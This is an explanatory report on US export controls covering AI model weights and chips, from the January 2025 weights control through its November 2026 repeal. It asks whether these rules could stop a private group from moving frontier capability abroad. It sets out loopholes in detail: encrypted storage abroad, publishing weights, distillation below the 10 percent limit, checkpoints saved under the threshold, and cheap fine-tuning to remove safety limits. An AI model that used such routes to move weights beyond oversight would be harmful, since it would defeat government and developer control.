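# Export controls on AI model weights and advanced chips: can they stop a private group from moving AI capability abroad?

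## What an export control is, and what would have to move

An export control is a law that forbids sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge out of a country without the government's permission. Governments use export controls to keep weapons, and civilian products with military uses, away from rivals. Since 2022 the United States has applied them to the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since January 2025 it has also tried, on and off, to apply them to AI models.

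The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US export rules for civilian items with possible military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the EAR, grants licenses under them and investigates violations. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act lets the President regulate exports and certain high-risk activities of Americans, and directs him to do so mainly through Commerce, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office.

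Most of this system targets foreign states and the firms that supply them. This report instead considers private groups, meaning people who control or can copy a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) and who act for themselves rather than for a state. A developer's leadership might want to move its best model to a country with friendlier laws, or a faction of employees might leave with a copy. Whether export controls would stop them depends on what the law counts as an export and how much of what they need has to cross a border.

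### When an export needs a license

Anyone may export without a license unless the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) "affirmatively state such a requirement", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736*, which lists what exporters may not do. An exporter must therefore determine whether the item is "subject to the EAR", meaning within the Bureau's jurisdiction, and then whether any provision requires a license for it.

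US export control jurisdiction is very broad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* covers everything located in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is now. It also covers foreign products if controlled US content exceeds a set share of their value, usually 25 percent, or 10 percent for shipments to a few embargoed or terrorism-designated countries. The foreign direct product rules extend US control to certain items that foreign factories make with US technology, software or equipment, which is how US law reaches AI chips made in Taiwan.

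Software or technology that its owner has posted on the internet for anyone to take is not subject to the EAR, and neither are research results that the researchers intend to publish. Those results become subject to the EAR once a company decides to keep them proprietary. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, which GAO describes as parameters that make the results of some operations count more heavily than others. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. BIS can no longer control weights once their developer publishes them, and Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can in practice contain their spread afterwards. The owners of a closed-weight model, one whose weights nobody has published, could also escape the export rules by publishing the weights, but they would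 lose the exclusive control that made the model worth moving.

Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* sets out the steps for checking. The exporter first looks up the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) on the Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips, for example, are under 3A090, and the computers that contain them are under 4A090. The entry gives the reasons for control, and in most cases a country chart shows whether those reasons require a license for the destination. Items not on the list are labeled EAR99 and can go to most places without a license.

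Whether an export needs a license can also depend on who receives it and how they will use it. An ordinary office computer might go to a school in Lisbon with only the usual customs records, but might need a license if the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations it considers a risk. Certain uses, such as work on nuclear or chemical weapons, also require a license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740* defines a license exception as a standing authorization to export under stated conditions without the license that would otherwise be required. Exceptions mostly apply to controls based on the item and the country, and only in a few cases to those based on the recipient or the use. No exception allows a person to deal in an item knowing that someone has exported it unlawfully or is about to. Under Part 736, "dealing" includes buying, financing, storing and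 using, so a foreign data center that knowingly ran unlawfully exported weights would itself be in breach.

Most of these tests are unlikely to restrict a private group moving to a friendly country, because the destination is an ally, nobody in the group is on a list and the use is commercial. Whether the group is restricted therefore depends on the item it is exporting and whether BIS controls that item even for allied countries. BIS can also impose a requirement on a single company by private notice (an "is informed" letter), as the Commerce Department did to the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026.

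### What counts as an export

Part 734 defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States, including taking an item out "in any manner". An export requires neither a sale nor a foreign customer. An engineer who flies from San Francisco to Zurich with controlled files on a drive has exported them, even if she keeps the drive in her pocket.

Sending, taking or storing unclassified software or technology is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it, no third party has the means to decrypt it, and the owner does not deliberately store it in a Country Group D:5 country (one under a US arms embargo, such as China). The sender and the recipient may be the same person, so the export rules would let the engineer store an encrypted copy of controlled weights in Zurich without a license. She would need permission later to do anything that releases the contents "to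 yourself or another person", or to hand over the key knowing that an unauthorized release will follow. BIS defines a release as disclosure to a foreign person, so it is less clear whether a US citizen would need permission to decrypt the file abroad and show it to nobody.

A deemed export happens without anything leaving the country. If an American engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats this as an export to India. The rule covers technology and source code, but not object code, the machine-readable form of a finished program. It doesn't apply to sharing with US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status, such as refugees, according to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports*. AI developers employ many foreign nationals, so a control on a model can disrupt work in a company's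 own laboratories well before it affects anyone's plans to move abroad.

A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, as when the engineer sends her files on from Zurich to Dubai. An item of US origin stays subject to the EAR however many times it changes hands, and a recent case shows that sending it through an allied country does not change this. Applied Materials, a US maker of chip-making machines, moved the assembly and testing of partly US-made equipment to South Korea after BIS put one of its customers on the Entity List. Its compliance staff concluded that the finished machines were foreign-made. BIS disagreed, and in February 2026 the company and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The penalty was twice the value of the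 transactions, which is the statutory maximum.

An in-country transfer is a change in who uses an item, or what it is used for, within one foreign country. For example, a data center company in Malaysia makes an in-country transfer if it sells its US-controlled chips to the firm next door.

Remote use fits none of these definitions well. Foreign customers reach most closed models over the internet while the weights stay on servers in the United States, so they get, in Reddie's words, "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Renting chips raises a similar difficulty. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the supplier ships nothing to the user. A November 2026 rule departs from that advice. A group in the United States that rented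 chips abroad to run its own model would still have to send the weights there, which is an ordinary export.

### What a relocating group would need

To continue a frontier developer's work abroad, a group needs the model weights, chips and enough electricity to run them, the code and know-how to train and operate models, and staff. Some of these are much harder to move than others.

A model's weights are stored as a file. One trillion weights at one byte each take up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A network link that carries 10 gigabits a second can transfer that in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. One trillion is a round figure, because developers of closed models seldom publish how large their models are. A model five times as large would take about 67 minutes over the same link, and it would fit on a few drives in a coat pocket.

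Code is even smaller. Training data is larger, but not large enough to be an obstacle. At four bytes per token (a word fragment), 20 trillion tokens of text take up 80 terabytes, which the same link can transfer in about 18 hours.

Know-how moves abroad with the people who have it. An American researcher may emigrate, and her general skill is not an item subject to the EAR. However, the EAR can cover what she tells foreign colleagues about a controlled technology, because BIS counts speech and writing as ways of releasing it. Part 736 separately limits what Americans may do abroad, but those limits concern weapons of mass destruction, missiles and military intelligence, not commercial AI work in a friendly country. Persuading enough of the right people to go is probably a harder obstacle than these rules.

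Advanced chips run in heavy servers that need buildings to house them. The H100, the Nvidia chip that many developers used for training in 2023 and 2024, usually comes in servers of eight that weigh about 130 kilograms and draw up to 10 kilowatts. A hundred thousand H100s fill 12,500 of these servers, which together weigh some 1,600 tonnes and draw around 125 megawatts before cooling. A group could not move that much equipment unnoticed, but it would not need to if it could buy or rent chips that are already abroad.

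How many chips a group needs depends on what it wants to do. To run a model, a computer must hold the weights in its chips' fast memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so a server with eight has 640, and one copy of the trillion-weight model takes two servers. A server with eight of Nvidia's later B200 chips has about 1,440 gigabytes, enough for one copy plus several hundred gigabytes for the conversations in progress. A university department could house the one or two servers needed to run a copy.

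They are not enough for a business. Suppose that a server produces 10,000 tokens a second across all its users, and that each active session takes 50. The server can carry 200 sessions at once. A hundred thousand simultaneous sessions, whether for paying customers or for copies of the model doing research, need 500 servers, or 4,000 chips. (Real output per server varies a great deal with the model and the length of the text.)

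Research also requires chips, because developers test new methods by training many trial models. A trial with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of a very large training run, takes 4,000 H100s about a week at the speed they reach in practice. It would take a single server of eight H100s almost ten years.

### Running a copy and training its successor

The full-scale run is where the numbers become hard for a private group. Take 10^26 operations, the amount of training computation above which the January 2025 rule controlled a closed model's weights, as Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, reported. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on paper and perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful ones in training, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. For 100,000 chips the sum is:

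10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

With fewer chips the same run takes proportionally longer.

| H100-class chips | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | about 500 years |
| 1,000 | about 8 years |
| 4,000 | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 9½ months |
| 100,000 | about 29 days |

Newer chips at least halve these times, and better training methods get more out of each operation. The table also leaves out the trial runs that come first, which add time. Neither correction is large enough to make up for the difference between sixteen chips and a hundred thousand.

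A control can therefore block one activity and leave the other alone. Strict limits on chip exports would do little against a group that wants only to run a copied model, since sixteen chips are easy to find in almost any country with a cloud computing industry. The same limits could keep that group from ever training a successor, and its copy would fall behind as developers elsewhere released better models. A control on weights can block copying but not training. If it holds, a group that already has a large data center abroad must train a model from scratch, which would take months and a great deal of money. But the control fails if even one copy gets out.

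Besides running a copied model, a group can train it further, to give it new skills or remove its safety limits, with a small fraction of the original computation. Further training that uses 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of the large run, takes about 18 days on sixteen H100s. A control on large clusters therefore would not stop a group that has the weights from making some changes to the model.

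### Dates of the main US measures

- January 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule on the 15th that widened the license requirements for advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it.
- May 2025: on the 13th, two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect.
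- January 2026: in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on the 15th, the agency moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- June 2026: by a letter of the 12th, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On the 26th, Reddie reports, it eased the control on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organizations.
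- November 2026: a new rule took effect on the 19th. It formally rescinded the January 2025 rule and, as Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes, required licenses for advanced chips bound for data centers anywhere that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and other D:5 countries, or in Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists five further countries to which chip exports now generally need a license: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

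## How the January 2025 rule controlled model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put model weights on the Commerce Control List under a new classification number, ECCN 4E091. No developer ever had to get a license under it, but it is probably still the US government's most detailed description of which weights to control, who may hold them and where.

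The "4" in 4E091 stands for computers and the "E" for technology; software has the letter D. BIS classed weights as technology, which brought them under the deemed export rule. That rule does not cover object code.

BIS gave regional stability as its main reason for controlling model weights and applied that reason to every destination. It added an anti-terrorism control for Iran, Syria and North Korea.

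### Parameters and operations

The entry covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". Parameters are the values a model learns during training, including its weights and biases. The definition set no minimum share of the parameters, so one layer, or one piece of a file split into twenty, was presumably covered too. The entry did not cover the model's code, its architecture (the arrangement of its mathematical steps) or its training data. BIS reasoned that other developers can often look these up or work them out, and that a model without trained weights produces meaningless output.

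Operations were the arithmetic steps in the main training run and in all later training, including fine-tuning, but not in collecting and cleaning the data. Developers had to count the steps the mathematics required, whatever hardware they used, so time chips spent idle did not add to the total.

The entry gives the example of a single layer with I inputs and O outputs, which has N = I × O weights. To process one piece of data, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2N operations. It then works backwards from the error, once to find how each weight should change and once to pass the error to the previous layer, which takes another 4N. Training on one piece of data therefore takes 6N operations, and training on D pieces takes 6ND.

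For a language model each token counts as one piece of data. Many large models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and only these active parameters enter the sum. A model with 10^12 active parameters and 1.7 × 10^13 training tokens needs:

6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations

This is just over the threshold. If the developer had stopped at 16.6 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.96 × 10^25 and the weights would have needed no license. Fine-tuning with another 5 × 10^23 operations, which would take 4,000 H100s less than four days, would then have brought them under 4E091. A copy saved shortly before the model crossed the threshold would have stayed outside 4E091, despite being almost as capable as the finished model.

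### Models outside the control

4E091 did not cover published weights, regardless of how much computation was used to train them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, partly because developers of closed models had better training methods that they did not share. It also saw benefits in open weights. Small companies build products such as translation tools on them, and independent researchers use them to study risks and defenses. BIS said this was its view "for now" and that the government would keep monitoring the risks.

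Developers could also train a published model further and keep the result private. The new version stayed uncontrolled if the added training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. (BIS's explanatory preamble to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.) This allowance made little difference in January 2025. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest published models of the time, and the full allowance would have raised the total to only 6.3 × 10^25. The allowance would have started to matter once someone published a model trained with more than about 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

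Closed models were also exempt if they were trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the most advanced published model on a range of widely used benchmarks. BIS exempted them because it saw no reason for anyone to steal a model when a better one was free to download. If matching the best published model would take 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, the threshold for closed models would in effect rise to 3 × 10^26. BIS specified that this number should not fall as algorithms improve.

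A developer could classify its own model if BIS had published guidance, or if the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy had published a technical opinion. Otherwise it could ask BIS for a decision.

This exemption would not always have worked as BIS intended, because the entry compares numbers of operations rather than the models themselves. In the preamble, BIS promised to exempt closed models that were less powerful than the best open one. But if a very efficient developer published an excellent model that others could match with 10^25 operations, an older closed model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and performed worse would still have needed a license.

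### Weights trained abroad on US-controlled chips

A developer could not escape the rule just by training its model outside the United States, because BIS added a foreign direct product rule for weights. That provision applied to any model that met the 4E091 definition if the foreign training facility's major components included advanced chips or computers subject to the EAR. US jurisdiction over chips made in Taiwan thus extended to weights trained on them. BIS argued that nobody could train a model of this size without advanced chips, and it had found many foreign developers using chips made with US technology.

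Suppose a French company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips near Paris. The company could have kept and used the weights there without a license, but it would have needed one to send a copy to a customer in Brazil, even though neither the company nor the customer was American. Fine-tuning the model or quantizing it (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory) would not have removed this requirement. BIS added that the requirement applied even if the company did this later work on uncontrolled chips.

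Even if a private group had left the United States without any weights, its future models could still have fallen under US control. If the group trained a new model on Nvidia chips in its host country, the weights would have become subject to the EAR once training passed 10^26 operations. The group could have avoided this only by training entirely on chips outside US jurisdiction, and it would have struggled to find enough of them.

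### Licenses, refusals and foreign employees

Exporters needed a license to send 4E091 weights to any country, including close allies such as Canada and the United Kingdom. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that weights can be stolen even from a trusted company in an allied country with strong export controls, and that thieves can then copy them and instantly send them anywhere. The license requirement did not cover use over the internet, so foreign customers could still use even the most advanced models through apps and application programming interfaces (APIs, which let other software send requests to a model).

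BIS planned to review many applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant persuaded it otherwise. It gave the example of a terrorist organization that obtains the weights of an advanced model and so gains permanent access to everything the model can do. BIS argued that after even one such diversion, it would be difficult to stop further copies from spreading.

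The document is inconsistent about which applications would face this presumption. The regulation applied it to end users with headquarters or an ultimate parent outside 19 listed places: the United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and the Gulf states were not on the list. In one passage of the preamble, BIS applied the presumption to every application. In another, BIS made the presumption depend on destination and promised a presumption of approval for the listed countries.

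The deemed export rule would have required licenses for many of the developers' own researchers, so BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in one of the 19 places. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at a San Francisco developer could work on its weights without a license, but would need one to do the same work in the San Francisco office of an Emirati company. The exemption did not cover employees who carried the weights out of the country.

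BIS also warned cloud companies about customers from outside the list. If the US subsidiary of a Saudi company, for example, rented chips in Texas to train a model above the threshold, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If the customer then exported them without a license, the cloud company risked liability for aiding the violation.

### License Exception AIA

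The only license exception for weights was License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It allowed exports without an application on three conditions:

- The recipient and its ultimate parent had their headquarters in one of the 19 listed places.
- The recipient was located outside Macau and the Country Group D:5 countries, which include China.
- The facility that stored the weights met BIS's requirements for its buildings, computers and staff.

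The location of the company's headquarters mattered most. A US developer could have used AIA to store its weights in Kenya, but a Kenyan company could not have used it to store them in Denmark.

For security, the data center had to meet the US government's FedRAMP High standard for cloud services, and an independent assessor had to confirm this every year. Its core server areas could have no windows. It also needed ways to detect tampering, and either guards on patrol day and night or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

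The weights had to be on dedicated devices that no other organization used. The operator had to review every connection that allowed direct or indirect access to the weights, and limit how much information could flow out. If data could flow out fast enough to extract the weights within six months, the connection had to be a narrow, well-defined API. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, or some 16,000 tokens a second at four bytes per token. Two servers that each produce 10,000 tokens a second would exceed it, so almost any commercial service would have needed such an API.

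Operators also had to vet everyone with access and exclude people on US sanctions lists and people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country. Each operator needed a program to detect insider threats, which might have caught an engineer copying files. It is less likely to have stopped a developer's leadership, who would have been in charge of it.

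These security requirements had a later deadline than the rest of the rule, January 15, 2026. For the eight months before that, companies could have used the exception without meeting them.

### One developer, three destinations

If a US developer had wanted to copy the weights of its model, trained with 1.02 × 10^26 operations, to its own data centers in Germany, the United Arab Emirates and China, it would have needed a license for each destination unless License Exception AIA applied.

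| Destination | License Exception AIA | If the developer had to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Available if the data center met the security requirements | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Available on the same terms | No presumption of denial in the regulation, but one in the preamble |
| China | Not available | No presumption of denial in the regulation, but one in the preamble |

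The entry for China looks odd because the regulation bases the presumption of denial on where the end user is headquartered, and here the end user is an American company. On a literal reading, the application would not have faced that presumption. But the preamble suggests the opposite, and it seems very unlikely that BIS would have approved the export.

If the developer had given the weights to a local partner in the Emirates, AIA would no longer have been available, and BIS would have reviewed a license application under a presumption of denial.

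If a developer's leaders had relocated by founding a new company in London and storing the weights in a secure data center there, AIA would have let the company receive them without asking BIS. In Abu Dhabi or Zurich, their license application would have faced a presumption of denial. BIS did not change the provision on encrypted storage, however, so they could still have kept a properly encrypted copy in either of those cities without a license.

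### Training computation as a measure of danger

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to control models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks. It used training computation as "a reasonable proxy" for what a model can do. Researchers have found that models with the same architecture generally perform better when developers train them with more computation. The measure is also practical because developers set a computation budget before training, so they know in advance whether a model will need a license. BIS accepted that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

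The Bureau of Industry and Security set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because it thought a lower one would achieve little. Companies around the world already stored weaker models, and foreign developers offered similar ones. Government experts expected the next generation of models, trained at that threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

BIS said that no existing open-weight model met the threshold. It did not say this about closed models, but by calling models at 10^26 operations the next generation, it implied that most of them were also below the threshold. Closed models soon passed it. In February 2025, a month after the rule, the developer xAI released Grok 3, which the research group Epoch AI estimated took a few times 10^26 operations to train. Such estimates are uncertain because outsiders have to work them out from the number of chips and the length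 of the training run.

A fixed threshold also becomes easier to reach every year. BIS noted in the rule that leading developers were increasing the scale of their models several-fold annually. A developer that starts at 5 × 10^25 and triples its computation each year passes 10^26 in less than eight months. Without regular updates, 4E091 would have gone from covering a few of the most advanced models to covering many ordinary ones. The only automatic adjustment was the exemption for closed models, which depended on what other developers chose to publish.

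The threshold could also miss capable models. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3, which by its own tests performed about as well as leading closed models. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 was exempt anyway because its weights were public, but a US developer that trained an equally efficient model and kept it closed could have sent the weights anywhere without a license under 4E091. The correlation BIS relied on holds for a fixed architecture, but developers keep changing their architectures and methods. They can also get better answers from a finished model by running it longer on each question, and the entry did not count that computation.

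The measure still had some use despite these weaknesses. In early 2025 the developers with the largest training runs also had most of the strongest models, and BIS had no agreed alternative test of how dangerous a model was. But a group that knew the threshold could have planned to avoid it.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. The student can gain much of the teacher's skill with far less computation than the teacher needed. BIS tried to prevent developers from using distillation to stay under the threshold.

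If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data toward the first model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count all the operations used to train it as well.

Suppose the 1.02 × 10^26-operation model is the teacher. The student has 10^11 active parameters and trains on 10^13 tokens, a fifth of which the teacher generated. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token.

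| What counts toward the student's total | Operations |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6 × 10^24 |
| Writing 2 × 10^12 tokens with the teacher | 4 × 10^24 |
| The teacher's training | 1.02 × 10^26 |
| Total | 1.12 × 10^26 |

The student's weights would have needed a license, although its own training used only 6 percent of the threshold amount.

The 10 percent limit left a large gap. A developer could have trained the student on ordinary text and then fine-tuned it on 100 billion tokens from the teacher. Those tokens would have been only 1 percent of the training data, so the total would have stayed at 6 × 10^24. How much a student can learn from such a small share depends on the task, but developers do use small sets of carefully chosen examples to teach a model a particular way of solving problems. A developer could also have taken the teacher's output out of the test by publishing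 it.

BIS would have struggled to enforce even the part of the rule that did apply. A foreign company can collect a closed model's answers over the internet and train a student model on them. The company usually doesn't know how many operations went into training the closed model, and an official who examines the student's weights cannot easily tell where the training data came from. A faction inside a developer could have used the same gap by training a small student on its employer's best model and leaving with the student's weights. Those weights might have needed no license under 4E091, although the employer could still have sued for theft of trade secrets.

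### Publication as a lawful way out

BIS confirmed in both 4E091 and its security requirements that developers could still avoid the control by publishing their weights. It wrote that nothing in the requirements prevented "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The exemption had no upper limit, so a developer that needed a license to send its weights to one customer in Switzerland could have published them to the whole world, including China, without a license.

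Most developers would not want to give up exclusive control of their models, but a private group might. If the group mainly wants to put a model beyond the US government's reach, publishing it achieves that. A faction that published its employer's model without permission would still have risked prosecution for theft.

Under the allowance for further training, a developer could have compromised by publishing an early version of its model and keeping an improved version closed. If the early version was trained with 1.02 × 10^26 operations, the developer could have moved the public weights abroad and trained them privately with up to 25 percent more computation, or 2.55 × 10^25 operations. This would take 4,000 H100s about six months. The improved version would still have been outside 4E091. Competitors would have had the early version but not the extra training, which often turns a general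 model into a useful product.

By publishing a new model's weights, a single developer could also have ended the controls on its competitors' older models, without any decision by BIS. If matching the new model would have taken 3 × 10^26 operations, 4E091 would no longer have covered any closed model trained with fewer operations.

BIS could have closed this gap only by restricting the publication of model weights. That would have meant losing the benefits it saw in open weights, and a US rule could not have stopped developers in China from publishing theirs.

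### Industry's objections

Companies had no formal chance to object before the rule came out, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export rules from the usual public consultation. The Bureau of Industry and Security invited comments until May 15, 2025, but the Commerce Department abandoned the rule before that date.

The loudest public criticism came from companies that sell chips and computing power. Nvidia called the rule misguided on the day BIS announced it, and complained that the government had drafted more than 200 pages of regulation in secret. It objected mainly to the limits on chip sales. The control on weights affected far fewer companies, and US developers could have used License Exception AIA for their own data centers in most of the world.

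Developers still had reasons to dislike the rule. A Swiss bank might want to run a model on its own servers to avoid sending customer data abroad. A US developer would have needed a license from BIS to give the bank the weights of its best model, and BIS's default would have been to deny it. The bank could have immediately downloaded a Chinese open-weight model instead. BIS answered that foreign customers could still use American models over the internet, but that does not help a customer that needs to keep its data in-house.

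The cost of compliance is harder to judge. BIS estimated that the whole rule, including the chip controls, would add only 800 submissions, but this figure leaves out the cost of building data centers to the required standard. Developers would also have had to classify their models using guidance that BIS might not yet have published.

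## From non-enforcement to repeal: the law on weights since May 2025

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the January rule, the Commerce Department rejected it in a press release as "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department said the requirements would have "stifled American innovation", as Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule.

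BIS left the rule's text in place. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the agency promised only not to enforce the new requirements before formally revoking them. The control on weights, ECCN 4E091, stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months.

Commerce was also unclear about whether it had completed the rescission. It wrote in a PDF of the press release dated May 12 that it had "initiated" a rescission, and on the web page of May 13 that it had "announced" one. An agency normally has to issue a new regulation to repeal an old one, and Commerce later told GAO that it had only started the process.

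Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists three guidance documents that BIS published on the same day. Two covered smuggled chips and chips made in China, and the third was a policy statement about training AI models. In the policy statement, BIS warned that supplying advanced chips or services to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese companies is a "red flag", a sign that the work may serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS added that a foreign company that did such training could be placed on the Entity List. None of the three documents concerned a developer that sends a finished model to a friendly country.

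In August 2025, a developer needed a license to give a Swiss bank the weights of a model covered by 4E091, but enforcement officials had orders not to investigate violations. Commerce could withdraw those orders, and the government usually has five years to bring an export case, so a later administration could have tried to punish a developer that exported without a license. A court would probably have been reluctant to penalize a company for relying on a public announcement. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

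### Senator Warren's question to GAO

On November 19, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires agencies to send every new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a fast procedure for striking the rule down.

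Commerce argued that the press release was only the first step towards a repeal, and that it merely told the public how the department would use its enforcement discretion. Commerce relied on *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 appeals court case under which an agency's action is final only if it completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. GAO replied that courts use this test to decide when someone may sue an agency, and that it has no bearing on what Congress may review.

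In decision B-337935 of May 12, 2026, GAO treated the two parts of the press release separately. The planned repeal was not final, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to complete it, so Congress had nothing to review yet. The order not to enforce the rule was final, applied to everyone the rule covered, and in practice suspended their duty to get licenses, so GAO held that the order was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. GAO compared it with a press statement in which the National Credit Union Administration had also lifted a legal duty, by telling certain credit unions that they no longer had to report their income from overdraft fees.

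The decision had little practical effect. GAO cannot order an agency to enforce a regulation, and Congress could have overturned the policy only with the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) shows that the Senate printed the decision on May 18, which in Senate practice starts the period for using the fast procedure. But even if a resolution had passed, BIS could still have chosen not to investigate anyone.

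### The draft of February 2026

On February 26, 2026, BIS sent a replacement rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS had written in the government's agenda of planned rules that it would rescind "portions" of the January 2025 rule, which left open whether it would keep the control on weights.

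The parts of the draft that reached the press concerned chips. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a system in which the conditions grew stricter with the size of the order, measured in Nvidia's GB300 chips:

- For up to 1,000 chips, exporters would have received quick approval.
- For medium-sized installations, they would have needed Commerce's permission before they could even apply for a license. The foreign operator would have had to disclose its business and let US officials inspect the site.
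- For 200,000 chips or more under one organization in one country, the buyer would probably have had to negotiate with the US government, and its own government would have had to give security assurances. The buyer would also have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

The investment condition followed earlier licenses for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Those licenses reportedly required a dollar of investment in the United States for every dollar spent in those countries. Tom's Hardware pointed out that applying the same terms elsewhere would in effect double the cost of a large cluster.

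A GB300 does roughly two and a half times as much training arithmetic as an H100. A thousand GB300s would need about three years for a training run of 10^26 operations, and 200,000 would need about six days. But a thousand have enough memory to hold about 200 copies of a trillion-weight model. A private group that had moved its weights abroad could therefore have run them commercially with chips from the lightest tier. To train a successor in a reasonable time, it would have had to accept inspections or enlist its host government.

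BIS withdrew the draft on March 13 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). A US official told Reuters that the proposal had never got past an early stage, but BIS had submitted it as a final rule. Tom's Hardware suspected that the government was divided over how to weigh national security against selling American technology abroad.

### The repeal of November 2026

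BIS formally repealed the weights control on November 19, 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), Federal Register document 2026-23529. (BIS writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" throughout, following an executive order.)

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS removed 4E091, License Exception AIA and section 734.9(l), the foreign direct product rule for weights. It also removed an exception for small chip orders and a program for approving data centers in advance. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster points out, and a license exception for chip manufacturing.

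The United States therefore still claims jurisdiction over Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, but no longer over a model merely because someone trained it on them. A French company that trains a large model near Paris can now send the weights to a customer in Brazil without asking BIS. If a private group trained a model from scratch abroad, its weights would also be outside US jurisdiction. The group's position is less clear if it fine-tunes a model it brought from the United States. The original weights remain subject to the EAR wherever they are, and the group would have to argue that its version is a new foreign product.

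BIS did not replace the control on weights. It turned to computing power instead, citing dangers similar to those it had described in January 2025.

One law firm concluded in *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (Legal 500, 2026) that the repeal "largely formalizes the existing position". That is true of BIS's behavior, since it had never enforced 4E091. But a developer that sends weights abroad after the repeal no longer has to worry that a later administration will enforce the old text against that export.

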